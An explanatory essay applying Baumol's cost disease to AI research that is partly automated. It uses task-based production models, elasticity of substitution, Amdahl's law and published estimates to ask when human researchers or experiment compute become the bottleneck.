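# Baumol's cost disease and human researchers in partly automated AI research

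## Baumol's cost disease and why research may suffer from it

Baumol's cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of an activity whose productivity grows more slowly than productivity elsewhere. Gray (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, traces the idea to a mid-1960s study of the performing arts by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. Economists have since used it to explain why tuition fees and city budgets keep rising even without waste. The same reasoning applies to research done partly by AI systems.

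Under partial automation, AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. As the AI's tasks get cheaper, the human-only tasks make up a growing share of the total cost. Because a project needs both kinds of task, the human-only ones may also come to limit how fast the project moves.

Suppose an AI laboratory wants to know whether a change to its training method helps. A researcher spends two days choosing what to test and judging the results, and eight days writing and debugging code. Then an AI system takes over the coding and finishes it in an hour for a few dollars. The work now takes just over two days instead of ten, a nearly fivefold speedup. Choosing and judging used to account for a fifth of the labour cost and now account for almost all of it, and an even better coding system can save at most one more hour.

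### The string quartet

Baumol and Bowen's standard example in *Performing Arts* (1966) is a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which needs four players and so takes three hours of human work. They remark that nobody has reduced that figure much, although engineers have kept finding ways to build a car with less labour (passage reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*).

They put productivity growth in the whole economy at roughly 2 percent a year over the preceding half-century. A car maker whose workers produce 2 percent more each year can pay them 2 percent more without raising the cost of a car. An orchestra has to raise its violinists' pay at about the same rate to keep them, but they still play the same three-hour concert, so the whole raise is added to the concert's cost. At 2 percent a year, wages double in 35 years, and the concert then costs twice as much relative to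 a car.

Concerts become more expensive because factories become more productive, even though musicians play as well as ever. The faster factory productivity grows, the faster the cost of concerts rises. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, a chapter he drafted in 1985, Baumol compared live violin playing with watchmaking. Over three hundred years, the number of watches one person could make in a year had risen more than a hundredfold. The productivity of live violin playing had probably not doubled, even counting the hours violinists save by flying to their engagements.

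### The two-sector model of 1967

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the example into a small model in which labour is the only cost. In the stagnant sector, L₁ workers produce Y₁ = aL₁, so output per worker stays at a. In the progressive sector, L₂ workers produce Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ, so output per worker grows at the rate r. Baumol assumed that both sectors pay the same wage, because in the long run workers leave an occupation whose pay falls behind. He set this wage at Weʳᵗ, so it also grows at the rate r.

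The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker. In the stagnant sector, this cost is Weʳᵗ/a, which rises without limit. In the progressive sector, the wage and output per worker grow at the same rate, so the cost stays constant at W/b. The ratio of the stagnant sector's cost to the progressive sector's is therefore (b/a)eʳᵗ.

The wage cancels out of that ratio, so relative cost rises at the rate r whether wages rise, stay flat or fall, as long as both sectors pay the same. Similarly, if researchers' pay in a laboratory does not change but the price of AI work falls by half, an hour of a researcher's time becomes twice as expensive relative to AI work.

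The argument so far requires no assumption about what people buy. Two further results do: the stagnant activity takes a growing share of total cost, and total growth slows down. Writers on AI often conflate these two results.

If buyers cut back in exact proportion as the price rises, the stagnant sector's share of cost stays the same and its output shrinks relative to the other sector's. Baumol thought this had happened to hand-made pottery and, in an extreme form, to stately homes. The share rises only where buyers keep buying most of the quantity despite the price, or want more of it as they grow richer. His examples were retailing and higher education. Later data he assembled with Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff suggest that services as a whole came close to this condition in the United States. By Baumol's account, the number of students graduated, concerts attended and tons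 of waste removed had fallen only slightly relative to the number of watches, shoes and shovels made, while services took up a growing share of the country's labour.

Baumol derived the slowdown from a stricter assumption, that the two outputs keep a fixed ratio. The ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive sector must then grow as Keʳᵗ, where K is a constant. If the size of the labour force is fixed, total output grows at the rate r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), which tends to zero. If r is 2 percent and the workers start out evenly divided, growth falls from 1 percent a year at the beginning to two-thirds of a percent after 35 years and about a quarter of a percent after a century, when 88 percent of the workers are in the stagnant sector.

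### Elasticity of substitution

A fixed ratio of inputs is an extreme case. More generally, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a laboratory spends equal sums on AI coding and human judgement, and the price of AI coding halves. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory buys about 1.4 times as much coding per hour of judgement. This is too little to offset the lower price, so the human share of spending on the two inputs rises from 50 to about 59 percent. If σ is 2, the laboratory buys four times as much coding per hour of judgement, and the human share falls to a third. If σ is 1, the shares do not change.

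Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. When σ is near 0, they are strong complements, like the players in a quartet.

Coey (2025), in an essay on AI and cost disease, uses an economy that makes only houses and code to show how σ affects growth. Productivity rises in coding but not in house-building. Total growth is the sum of each product's growth rate weighted by its share of spending. Houses contribute nothing, so total growth equals code's share of spending times code's growth rate. Whenever σ is below 1, and not only when the two products are consumed in fixed proportions, code's share shrinks towards zero and total growth does too.

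The result depends on how one measures output, however. Coey notes that if statisticians valued code at fixed prices, total growth need not fall to zero, because the amount of code could keep increasing without bound. He also argues that growth near zero need not be bad news, since an economy can reach that point after becoming enormously richer, with so much code that a little more barely affects total spending. Similarly, in the laboratory example, the human-only tasks went from a fifth of the labour cost to nearly all of it while the work became almost five times faster. A high human share therefore means that further gains in the tasks already automated will add little, but it is not evidence that research is slow.

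The slowdown also depends on two conditions that aren't needed for the share to rise. First, productivity in the stagnant activity has to stay flat. If it grows slowly, overall growth settles at that slow rate instead of falling to zero. Second, the work has to stay in the stagnant sector. If AI takes over a task that people used to do, the calculation has to be redone with the new division of labour.

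Oulton argues in *Must the growth rate decline?*, a Bank of England paper, that Baumol's slowdown follows only if every industry makes final goods. Many of the service industries that had grown fastest, such as finance and business services, sell largely to other firms, so the slowdown need not follow. Research is also an input to other industries, so a shift of workers into research need not slow the economy's growth. This is less reassuring for research itself if all the productivity gains come in the automated tasks and none in the human ones.

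Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2016) find that the movement of activity into industries with low productivity growth considerably reduced US productivity growth after the war. But their model predicts that the future loss will be no larger than the past one, because the stagnant industries do not take over the economy. This forecast comes from a model fitted to one country and concerns whole industries, but it is a reason not to assume that a rising share will keep rising to 100 percent.

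### Activities that mix fast and slow inputs

A concert is nearly all labour, but research has always combined people and equipment. The extension of Baumol's argument that fits research best is in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, where Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985) coined the term "asymptotic stagnancy" for an activity that combines an input whose cost falls fast with one whose cost does not. At first the activity looks highly progressive, since most of its cost lies in the input that is getting cheaper. But as that input gets cheaper, its share of the total cost shrinks, and the other input comes to account for most of the cost. The blog Asymptosis, in *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities*, quotes their summary that the progressive component is "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position". The activity eventually behaves like any other stagnant service.

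Computing was their example. As hardware became cheaper, a growing share of budgets went to software and other work that people did by hand. Baumol repeats an estimate that this share rose from perhaps 20 percent to some 80 percent during the 1970s.

Suppose a computing department spends 80 on hardware and 20 on programmers, and keeps using the same amount of each. For programmers to go from 20 to 80 percent of the budget, the price of hardware has to fall sixteenfold, which cuts the hardware bill from 80 to 5 and the total from 100 to 25. A second sixteenfold fall cuts the hardware bill to about 0.3 and the total to a little over 20. The second improvement is just as impressive as engineering, but it saves less than a fifth of the remaining cost, whereas the first saved three-quarters.

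Real departments did not keep their quantities fixed, and Baumol hedged the 20 and 80 percent figures with "perhaps" and "some". The figures show that the handicraft share can rise very quickly, but they don't measure how much computing work people got for their money.

### Research as a stagnant activity

Baumol and Wolff had already connected the argument to research in *Feedback from productivity growth to R & D* (1983). Baumol's later chapter describes a feedback loop for information activities in general, in which he included basic research and R&D. Research raises productivity in manufacturing and in other services. That raises the relative price of everything that still needs a lot of human labour, including some types of research. Firms treat information as one input among several, so when it becomes more expensive they use less of it, or at least expand their use of it more slowly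 than they would have. Productivity growth then slows, the relative price of research rises more slowly, and research picks up again.

Such a loop can swing back and forth indefinitely. Baumol thought it could also increasingly impede productivity growth and end the whole process, unless public policy prevented this. His evidence for the swings was yearly figures for American productivity growth from 1884 to 1969, which rise and fall more often than the business cycle does. This evidence is weak, since many things make annual productivity figures jump. Baumol claimed only that the loop might be part of the explanation.

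The loop requires firms to buy less research as its price rises. If σ is between 0 and 1, firms do this while still spending a larger share of their money on research, so the loop is consistent with the rising cost share.

A harder question is whether research belongs among the stagnant activities at all. Baumol argued that productivity grows slowly in concerts and teaching because the labour is itself the product. A teacher who takes on twice as many pupils, for example, gives each of them less. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product, and someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it.

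By that test a research result looks much more like an air conditioner than a concert, because a better training method is worth the same however few human hours it took. The exceptions would be tasks where a laboratory wants a person to decide as a matter of principle, such as what to build. Other tasks are human-only because AI cannot yet do them, and that may change. In 1985, for example, Baumol listed software with teaching as an essentially handicraft activity, but in the laboratory case it is the part that the machine took over.

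### The inputs of AI research

Applying the argument to AI research requires distinguishing several inputs. Researcher time (L) is the total work that human researchers supply, and most models of the subject hold it fixed. AI labour (X) is the research work that AI does, measured in researcher-equivalents. It grows when a laboratory devotes more inference compute to it (here, the computing power used to run trained models as automated researchers) and when the models need less compute for the same work. Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial training runs and tests of ideas.

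AI labour corresponds to the progressive sector and researcher time to the stagnant one. If the two are complements, the tasks that only humans can do limit total output, however abundant everything else becomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, calls such tasks "weak links".

Experiment compute doesn't fit neatly into either role. Computing power gets cheaper over time, as hardware did in the 1970s, but a laboratory with more AI labour also has more ideas to test, so its demand for compute rises. Compute spending can also greatly reduce the human share of a project's cost. In the training-method example, the researcher's two days make up nearly all the labour cost once the code is almost free. If a trial run costs nine times as much as those two days, the human share of the project's total cost is about 10 percent.

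## How cheap automated work raises the human share of cost and caps research output

How much human-only tasks hold research back depends on the number of such tasks, the amount of AI labour a laboratory has, and how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines these factors in one formula. The automated share α grows over time in the full model, but holding it fixed isolates the effect of cheaper AI labour.

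### Research as a set of tasks

Growth economists have usually measured research effort with a single number, the total supply of effective researchers. In such a model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a limited AI system could replace people at everything.

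Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, as Aghion, Jones and Jones did for the economy. No amount of AI labour contributes anything to the tasks that only humans can do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people must still decide which matrix to invert.

In the model, AI labour and researcher time add together within any task that AI can do. Quality and quantity are also interchangeable within a task, so an AI system that gets better at coding counts as more AI labour. Even superhuman coding does not change which tasks only humans can do.

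Tasks can only partly substitute for one another, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is between 0 and 1. If σ = 0.5, for example, research output is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task. Suppose half the tasks get 1 unit of work and the other half get 3. Output is then 1.5, below the ordinary average of 2, because extra work on some tasks can't fully make up for too little on others. If every task got 2 units, output would be 2. A laboratory therefore does best to spread each kind of labour evenly over the tasks it uses that labour for.

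If AI labour X covers the automated tasks and researcher time L covers the human-only ones, each automated task gets X/α and each human-only task gets L/(1−α). Combining them gives research output R:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The X term represents the automated tasks, and the L term represents the human-only ones. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so each term shrinks as its input grows. The outer exponent is also negative, so a smaller sum gives a larger output. The weights α^(1/σ) and (1−α)^(1/σ) reflect both the number of tasks of each kind and how thinly the labour spreads over them. At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/L.

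R measures research work per year in researcher-equivalents, so L researchers working without any AI produce R = L. Because R measures work rather than discoveries, the effect of R on progress needs a separate assumption. Tadepalli assumes that doubling R at most doubles the rate of AI progress at a given level of technology, and less than doubles it if parallel projects duplicate one another.

The model also leaves out experiment compute, so its human cost share is the researchers' share of spending on researcher time and AI labour alone.

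### How researchers move to the human-only tasks

The formula holds only when α is at most X/(L+X). There is then enough AI labour for each automated task to get at least as much work as each human-only task, even with no researchers helping. With less AI labour, some researchers have to keep working on automated tasks.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks (α = 0.5), and a laboratory has AI labour worth half its research staff (L = 1 and X = 0.5). Then X/(L+X) is one-third, which is less than α. If researchers worked only on the tasks AI can't do, those tasks would get 2 units of work each and the automated tasks would get 1. The laboratory does better by keeping a quarter of its researcher time on tasks that AI can also do. Every task then gets 1.5 units, and output is 1.5.

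In this range, output is L + X. Each extra unit of AI labour lets people move from an automated task to a human-only one, so it adds as much research as an extra unit of researcher time. The human cost share is L/(L+X), which falls as AI labour grows. The share is two-thirds in this example and reaches one-half at X = 1. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the share would fall to 10 percent before rising again.

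Cost disease therefore sets in only after AI labour has taken over the tasks it can do. A laboratory whose human share of labour cost is still falling may not have reached that point.

When AI labour X reaches αL/(1−α), no researchers are left on the automated tasks. They all work on the remaining fraction 1−α of tasks, so every task, automated or not, gets 1/(1−α) times as much work as before. Research output has grown by the same factor, whatever the value of σ. With 50 percent of tasks automated, output doubles, and this takes as much AI labour as human labour. With 90 percent automated, output rises tenfold, and this takes nine times as much AI labour as human labour.

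Computer architects know this limit as Amdahl's law. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives a program's speedup on N processors as 1/((1−P) + P/N), where P is the fraction of the work that processors can share. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1−P). In the ten-day project described earlier, coding took eight days, so P is 0.8. If an AI system does those 64 working hours of coding in one hour, N is 64. The speedup is then 4.7, and no coding system could raise it above 5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same bound to AI-assisted work in general, with the novel part of a job replacing the part that processors cannot share.

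The law assumes that the division between the two kinds of work is fixed, as does a constant α. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) adds that the simple derivation neglects the time processors spend communicating and synchronising. The counterpart in a laboratory is the time people spend writing instructions for AI systems and reading their output. This is new human-only work, so an estimate of α based on the old list of tasks would put the limit too high.

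Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes this movement of people inside the company. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic expects them to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which makes up a "single-digit fraction" of the work.

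That is a company's loose description of its own work, and the gain depends heavily on the exact percentage. Concentrating people on the human-only work gives an elevenfold gain if that work is 9 percent of the total, and a hundredfold gain if it is 1 percent.

### The human ceiling

Amdahl's law is about finishing a fixed job sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which applies when people use faster machines to take on bigger problems. If coding were nearly free, a laboratory might test twenty versions of a training method where it used to test one. A researcher would still have to judge the results, but two days of judgement might then produce a better method. How much this helps depends on σ.

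As X grows without limit, the automated term in the formula shrinks to zero. Only the human term is left, and it simplifies to

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the human ceiling, the most research that a staff of L can produce at a given automated share. It is the product of two gains. Concentrating researchers on the human-only tasks multiplies output by 1/(1−α), and unlimited work on the automated tasks multiplies it by a further 1/(1−α)^(σ/(1−σ)). If σ is near 0, extra automated work is useless without extra human work to match it, so the second factor is close to 1 and the ceiling is the same as the limit in Amdahl's law.

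With α and σ both at 0.5 and L at 1, each gain is a factor of two and the ceiling is 4. Output reaches 2 when AI labour equals the human staff, 3.6 when it is ten times as large, and 3.96 when it is a hundred times as large. The first unit of AI labour thus adds one unit of output, while the last ninety together add about a third of a unit.

Automating more tasks would help far more at that point. If the laboratory had AI labour of 100 and AI learned to do 60 percent of the tasks instead of 50, output would rise from 3.96 to 6.1. Hiring more researchers would also help, since the ceiling on output is proportional to their number.

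The ceiling limits how much research the staff can do in a year. A laboratory at the ceiling would keep making discoveries, but buying more AI labour would no longer speed it up.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, arrive at the same factor for a whole economy, with machines in place of AI labour. When people concentrate on fewer tasks, they do more work on each, which raises output because the tasks are complements.

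They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity (output relative to capital and labour combined) would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. This suggests that a fixed automated share severely limits growth over seven decades, although the figure is uncertain. The paper is a preliminary draft, it assumes a σ of 0.3, and its data on which tasks businesses had automated in each year come from a language model's answers.

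### What cost shares show about the value of a researcher

The formula for R describes quantities of work. To get from these to cost, we can assume that a laboratory produces a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. If its last dollar spent on AI labour yielded more research than its last dollar spent on researchers, it could save money by shifting some spending to AI labour. The mix is cheapest when the last dollar spent on each yields the same amount of research.

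*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to connect budgets with output. If 1 percent more of every input gives 1 percent more research, as in Tadepalli's formula, then an input's share of cost equals the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more of that input. For example, if researchers account for 91 percent of the cost, they receive 91 percent of the money for a 1 percent expansion of every input. Since every extra dollar yields the same amount of research, they also account for 91 percent of the extra output. So 1 percent more researcher time raises output by 0.91 percent, and 1 percent more AI labour raises it by 0.09 percent.

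The table applies this to the earlier example, in which α and σ are 0.5 and researcher time is 1. The price column gives the price of a unit of AI labour, relative to a unit of researcher time, at which a laboratory would choose the amount of AI labour in that row.

| AI labour (X) | Relative price of AI labour | Research output (R) | Human cost share | Gain from 1% more researcher time | Gain from 1% more AI labour |
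|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 1/100 | 3.6 | 91% | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | 3.96 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |

When the price of AI labour falls to a hundredth of its previous level, the laboratory buys only ten times as much, so its spending on that labour falls to a tenth. Researchers' share of labour costs rises from 50 to 91 percent, which is Baumol's cost disease.

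AI also raises the output gained from extra researcher time. Before the laboratory had any AI, an extra unit of researcher time added 1 unit of output. With AI labour at 10, it adds 3.3 units, while an extra unit of AI labour adds 0.033, so the laboratory would pay up to a hundred times as much for a unit of researcher time as for a unit of AI labour. With unlimited AI labour, an extra unit of researcher time would add 4 units, in line with the ceiling.

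AI labour as a whole can be valuable even when its share of cost is low. In the middle row, it accounts for 9 percent of the cost, but if the laboratory lost all of it, researchers would have to do every task again and output would fall from 3.6 to 1. The cost share measures what a little more of an input would add, and more of a plentiful input can add almost nothing even when the input is indispensable.

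Jones and Tonetti point to a similar pattern in the share of American business income paid for the use of computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. The computer share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They interpret the fall as what one would expect when σ is below 1. This evidence is only suggestive, because the share also depends on how many tasks computers take over, and the figures are not specific to research.

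Jones and Tonetti's formula for the labour share also shows how far output is below its ceiling. If s is the human cost share, unlimited AI labour could multiply current output by 1/s^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 this equals 1/s, so a laboratory with a human share of 50 percent could double its output, while one with a share of 91 percent could add only about a tenth. At σ = 0.83, the laboratory with a 50 percent share could increase its output about 29-fold. How close a laboratory is to its ceiling therefore depends on σ as well as on its human cost share.

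Real budgets may also depart from the cheapest mix. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares would still reflect what a company believes each input is worth. Shortages can distort the shares, however. A laboratory that cannot hire enough good researchers at the going salary would gain more from another researcher than you would infer from its spending on salaries, and one that cannot get enough chips would gain more from additional AI labour than you would infer from its spending on compute.

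### How high the ceiling is

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. The values 0.61 and 0.83 below are the central value and the upper end of the range in Tadepalli's calibration, and both come from another model. Each ceiling is a multiple of what the same researchers would produce without AI. The last two columns assume 90 percent automation and AI labour worth a hundred times the laboratory's human staff.

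| σ | Ceiling, 50% automated | Ceiling, 90% automated | Output, 90% automated, X = 100 | Human cost share, 90% automated, X = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | near 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 68 | 34% |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 | 82 | 15% |

All four values of σ are below 1, so the automated and human-only tasks are complements in every row. Each row therefore has a ceiling on research output, and the human share of cost would approach 100 percent if AI labour became cheap enough. Since this is true of every row, we can infer very little about how much human researchers hold back a particular laboratory from the fact that human and AI work are complements.

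With σ near 0, a laboratory at 90 percent automation gets its full tenfold gain from AI labour equal to nine times its staff, and any further AI labour is wasted. With σ at 0.83, the ceiling of 760,000 has no practical effect. Tadepalli proves that output also can never exceed L + X, which is 101 in this example, and the laboratory's output of 82 is already fairly close to that limit. The supply of AI labour is therefore the constraint.

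Output also approaches the ceiling much more slowly when σ is high. At 50 percent automation and σ = 0.5, output reaches half the ceiling when AI labour equals the human staff. At σ = 0.83, reaching half the ceiling, an output of about 30 out of a possible 59, takes AI labour equal to about ten thousand times the staff.

The difference affects what a laboratory should buy next. If the laboratory with 90 percent of its tasks automated and AI labour of 100 doubles its AI labour, output does not change when σ is near 0, rises by 29 percent when σ is 0.5, and rises by 79 percent when σ is 0.83. Doubling the number of researchers instead would double output when σ is near 0, but would add only about 11 percent when σ is 0.83.

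## What is known about how well AI labour substitutes for researchers

Nobody has yet measured σ for AI labour and human researchers. Tadepalli, whose formula for research output depends on it, writes that "no estimate of σ exists". Economists who model AI research borrow a value from studies of capital and labour in general. The closest measurement from AI laboratories is for researchers and experiment compute.

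### Values borrowed from the wider economy

Tadepalli lists the values that three models use for the elasticity between tasks. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI progress uses 0.67. GATE, a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 0.61, with a range of 0.17 to 0.83. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh use 0.5 in a 2024 paper on scenarios for advanced AI.

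The three central values have fairly similar consequences. If a laboratory spends equal sums on researchers and AI labour, and the price of AI labour then falls to a hundredth of its initial level while the automated share stays fixed, researchers' share of the combined spending rises to 91 percent if σ is 0.5, 86 percent if it is 0.61 and 82 percent if it is 0.67. GATE's range is much less informative, because the share would be 98 percent at the bottom of the range and 69 percent at the top. The human ceiling is even more sensitive to σ.

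The agreement on roughly 0.5 to 0.67 is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Tadepalli, all three models draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so they are not three separate measurements of substitution in research.

There are reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. Capital includes office buildings, lorries and machine tools, most of which cannot do a researcher's work. Also, σ in Tadepalli's model measures substitution between tasks, so how easily a factory replaces workers with machines is weak evidence of whether a laboratory can make up for poor judgement with more coding.

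An economy-wide estimate also combines several kinds of adjustment. When wages rise, firms use more machines for tasks that machines already do, they mechanise new tasks, and customers switch to products that need less labour. Tadepalli's formula treats mechanising new tasks as a rise in the automated share α, not as part of σ. An estimate that includes it could therefore overstate how easily research tasks substitute for one another.

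An elasticity (σ) fitted to gradual changes in wages and machine prices may not hold when the price of AI labour falls a hundredfold. The formula uses the same σ at every price for mathematical convenience, and nobody has tested whether σ stays constant for research.

Tadepalli's calibration reflects some of this doubt. It uses 0.61 as the central value of σ but treats every value from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely. This range excludes values of 1 or more, at which there would be no human ceiling. The exclusion is an assumption, since no data on AI research rule such values out.

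### What laboratories' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily AI laboratories can replace labour with experiment compute. This elasticity, σₑ, differs from Tadepalli's σ. The paper's data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

The method assumes that each laboratory picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If pay rises relative to the price of compute, the laboratory should use more compute per employee, and the size of this response reveals σₑ. With K for experiment compute, H for the number of staff, w for average pay and r for the price of a unit of compute, the relationship is

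ln(K/H) = σₑ ln(w/r) + constant

If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per employee roughly triples when σₑ is 0.5 and rises about 380-fold when σₑ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu fitted this relationship to 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and compared each laboratory only with itself in other years. They estimated σₑ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make experiment compute and labour easy substitutes.

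They then changed the definition of the compute input. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about how an idea will work in a large one, so the experiments a laboratory needs may have to grow along with its best models. In this second version, the input is the number of experiments the laboratory can run at close to the scale of its frontier models. That number is proportional to K/T, where T is the compute used to train those models, and the relationship becomes

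ln(K/H) = σₑ ln(w/r) + (1−σₑ) ln T + constant

The estimate of σₑ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and frontier-scale experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

### Why the two results disagree

The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. Suppose that pay stays the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a laboratory's staff grows tenfold. Suppose also that the compute it uses for research and the compute it uses to train its best model each grow a thousandfold.

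Compute per employee has then risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in its relative price, which implies a σₑ of 2. But each frontier-scale experiment needs a thousand times as much compute as before, so it costs a hundred times as much. The laboratory can run as many experiments as at the start, but only a tenth as many per employee. That tenfold fall after a hundredfold rise in price implies a σₑ of 0.5. The same spending therefore makes labour and compute look like substitutes if compute is measured in arithmetic operations, and like complements if it is measured in frontier-scale experiments.

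Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They consider the data for the all-compute version better, but note that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if that version were right. This is evidence against the all-compute version, but it doesn't establish the other one, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse when both models are wrong.

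They also re-estimated both versions in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σₑ, all experiment compute | σₑ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
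| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for frontier-scale experiments, although an estimate of −0.77 is far enough below zero to suggest a problem with the model or the data. But it overstates how similar the all-compute results are. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σₑ to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether they are complements or substitutes.

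The last row corrects for the possibility that something else raises both pay and compute use. If researchers became better at using compute, for example, laboratories might pay them more and give them more compute, so the two would rise together even if neither replaced the other. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the variation in pay that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. This changed the results little, but the correction is less reliable in the frontier-experiment version, where local wages are only a borderline predictor of the relevant variation.

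### How good the data are

The standard errors in the table understate the uncertainty, because much of the data is guesswork. Whitfill and Wu's simulations, which allow for errors in the data, give standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42 for the main estimates.

Their headcounts include all staff, not just researchers. Average pay for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 comes from financial statements. For other years and laboratories, they estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips they thought each laboratory was using.

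The weakest figure is the one for experiment compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 percent of R&D compute and final training runs took 10 percent. This makes the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, although the two estimates may rest on different definitions of research and training.

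The assumed ratio of research to training compute would distort the results if the true ratio changed over time. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, only the constant in the regression would change. The frontier-experiment result is especially sensitive to changes in the ratio, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate "badly wrong". The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier-experiment regression, so its very close fit to the data is little evidence that it is right.

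Better algorithms also complicate the all-compute version. If they let a laboratory run the same experiment with less compute, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental rates. Correcting for this would move the estimate of 2.58 towards 1, but not below it. For instance, if algorithms improved as fast as compute became cheaper relative to pay, σₑ would be about 1.8. The frontier-experiment version needs no such correction as long as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research and training by the same proportion.

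### Why neither result measures σ

Even perfect data of this kind would not show how well AI labour replaces researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume, with some doubt about 2024, that AI did no research work in the period they studied. The compute in their data ran experiments people had designed, whereas AI labour runs on inference compute and designs some of the experiments itself.

Their model of an intelligence explosion assumes that an AI system arrives that is a perfect substitute for human researchers, and it adds the AI's work to the researchers' work. Their σₑ then describes how well research work, human or AI, can make up for a lack of experiments. Tadepalli treats the estimates as indirect evidence about σ, because they concern the fit between machines and people in research, and uses the result near zero to justify the bottom of the calibration's range. But a laboratory could find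 that AI replaces its researchers easily while neither can replace experiments, or the reverse.

### Experiment compute as the scarce input

If the frontier-experiment result is roughly right, the input whose share of cost grows may be experiment compute and not researcher time.

In the earlier example, AI can do half of a laboratory's tasks, σ is 0.5 and AI labour costs a hundredth as much as researcher time. Research work then costs 30 percent of what it cost without AI, and researchers account for 91 percent of that bill. In a version with experiments, the laboratory spent 50 on researchers and 50 on experiment compute for each project before AI. If σₑ is zero, every project still needs the same experiments. The bill for research work falls to about 15, of which nearly 14 goes to researchers, while experiments still cost 50.

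Researchers' share of the total cost has then fallen from 50 to 21 percent, and experiment compute's share has risen to 77 percent. People have become the expensive part of research work, as in Baumol's argument, but the cost of research work as a whole is falling.

If σₑ is 2.58, the same fall in the cost of research work would instead raise researchers' share of the total from 50 to about 79 percent. The laboratory would plan its experiments more carefully, run fewer for each result and spend far more on research work than on compute. The human cost share therefore depends on σₑ as well as σ, and existing estimates of σₑ do not show whether the share would rise or fall.

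The two cases also differ in what would speed up research. If σₑ is zero and a laboratory is already using all its experiment compute, neither more AI labour nor more researchers will help. Automating the human-only tasks would save money but would not produce results any faster. If the laboratory then bought many more chips, researcher time could become the limit again, because the limiting input depends on how much of each input the laboratory has.

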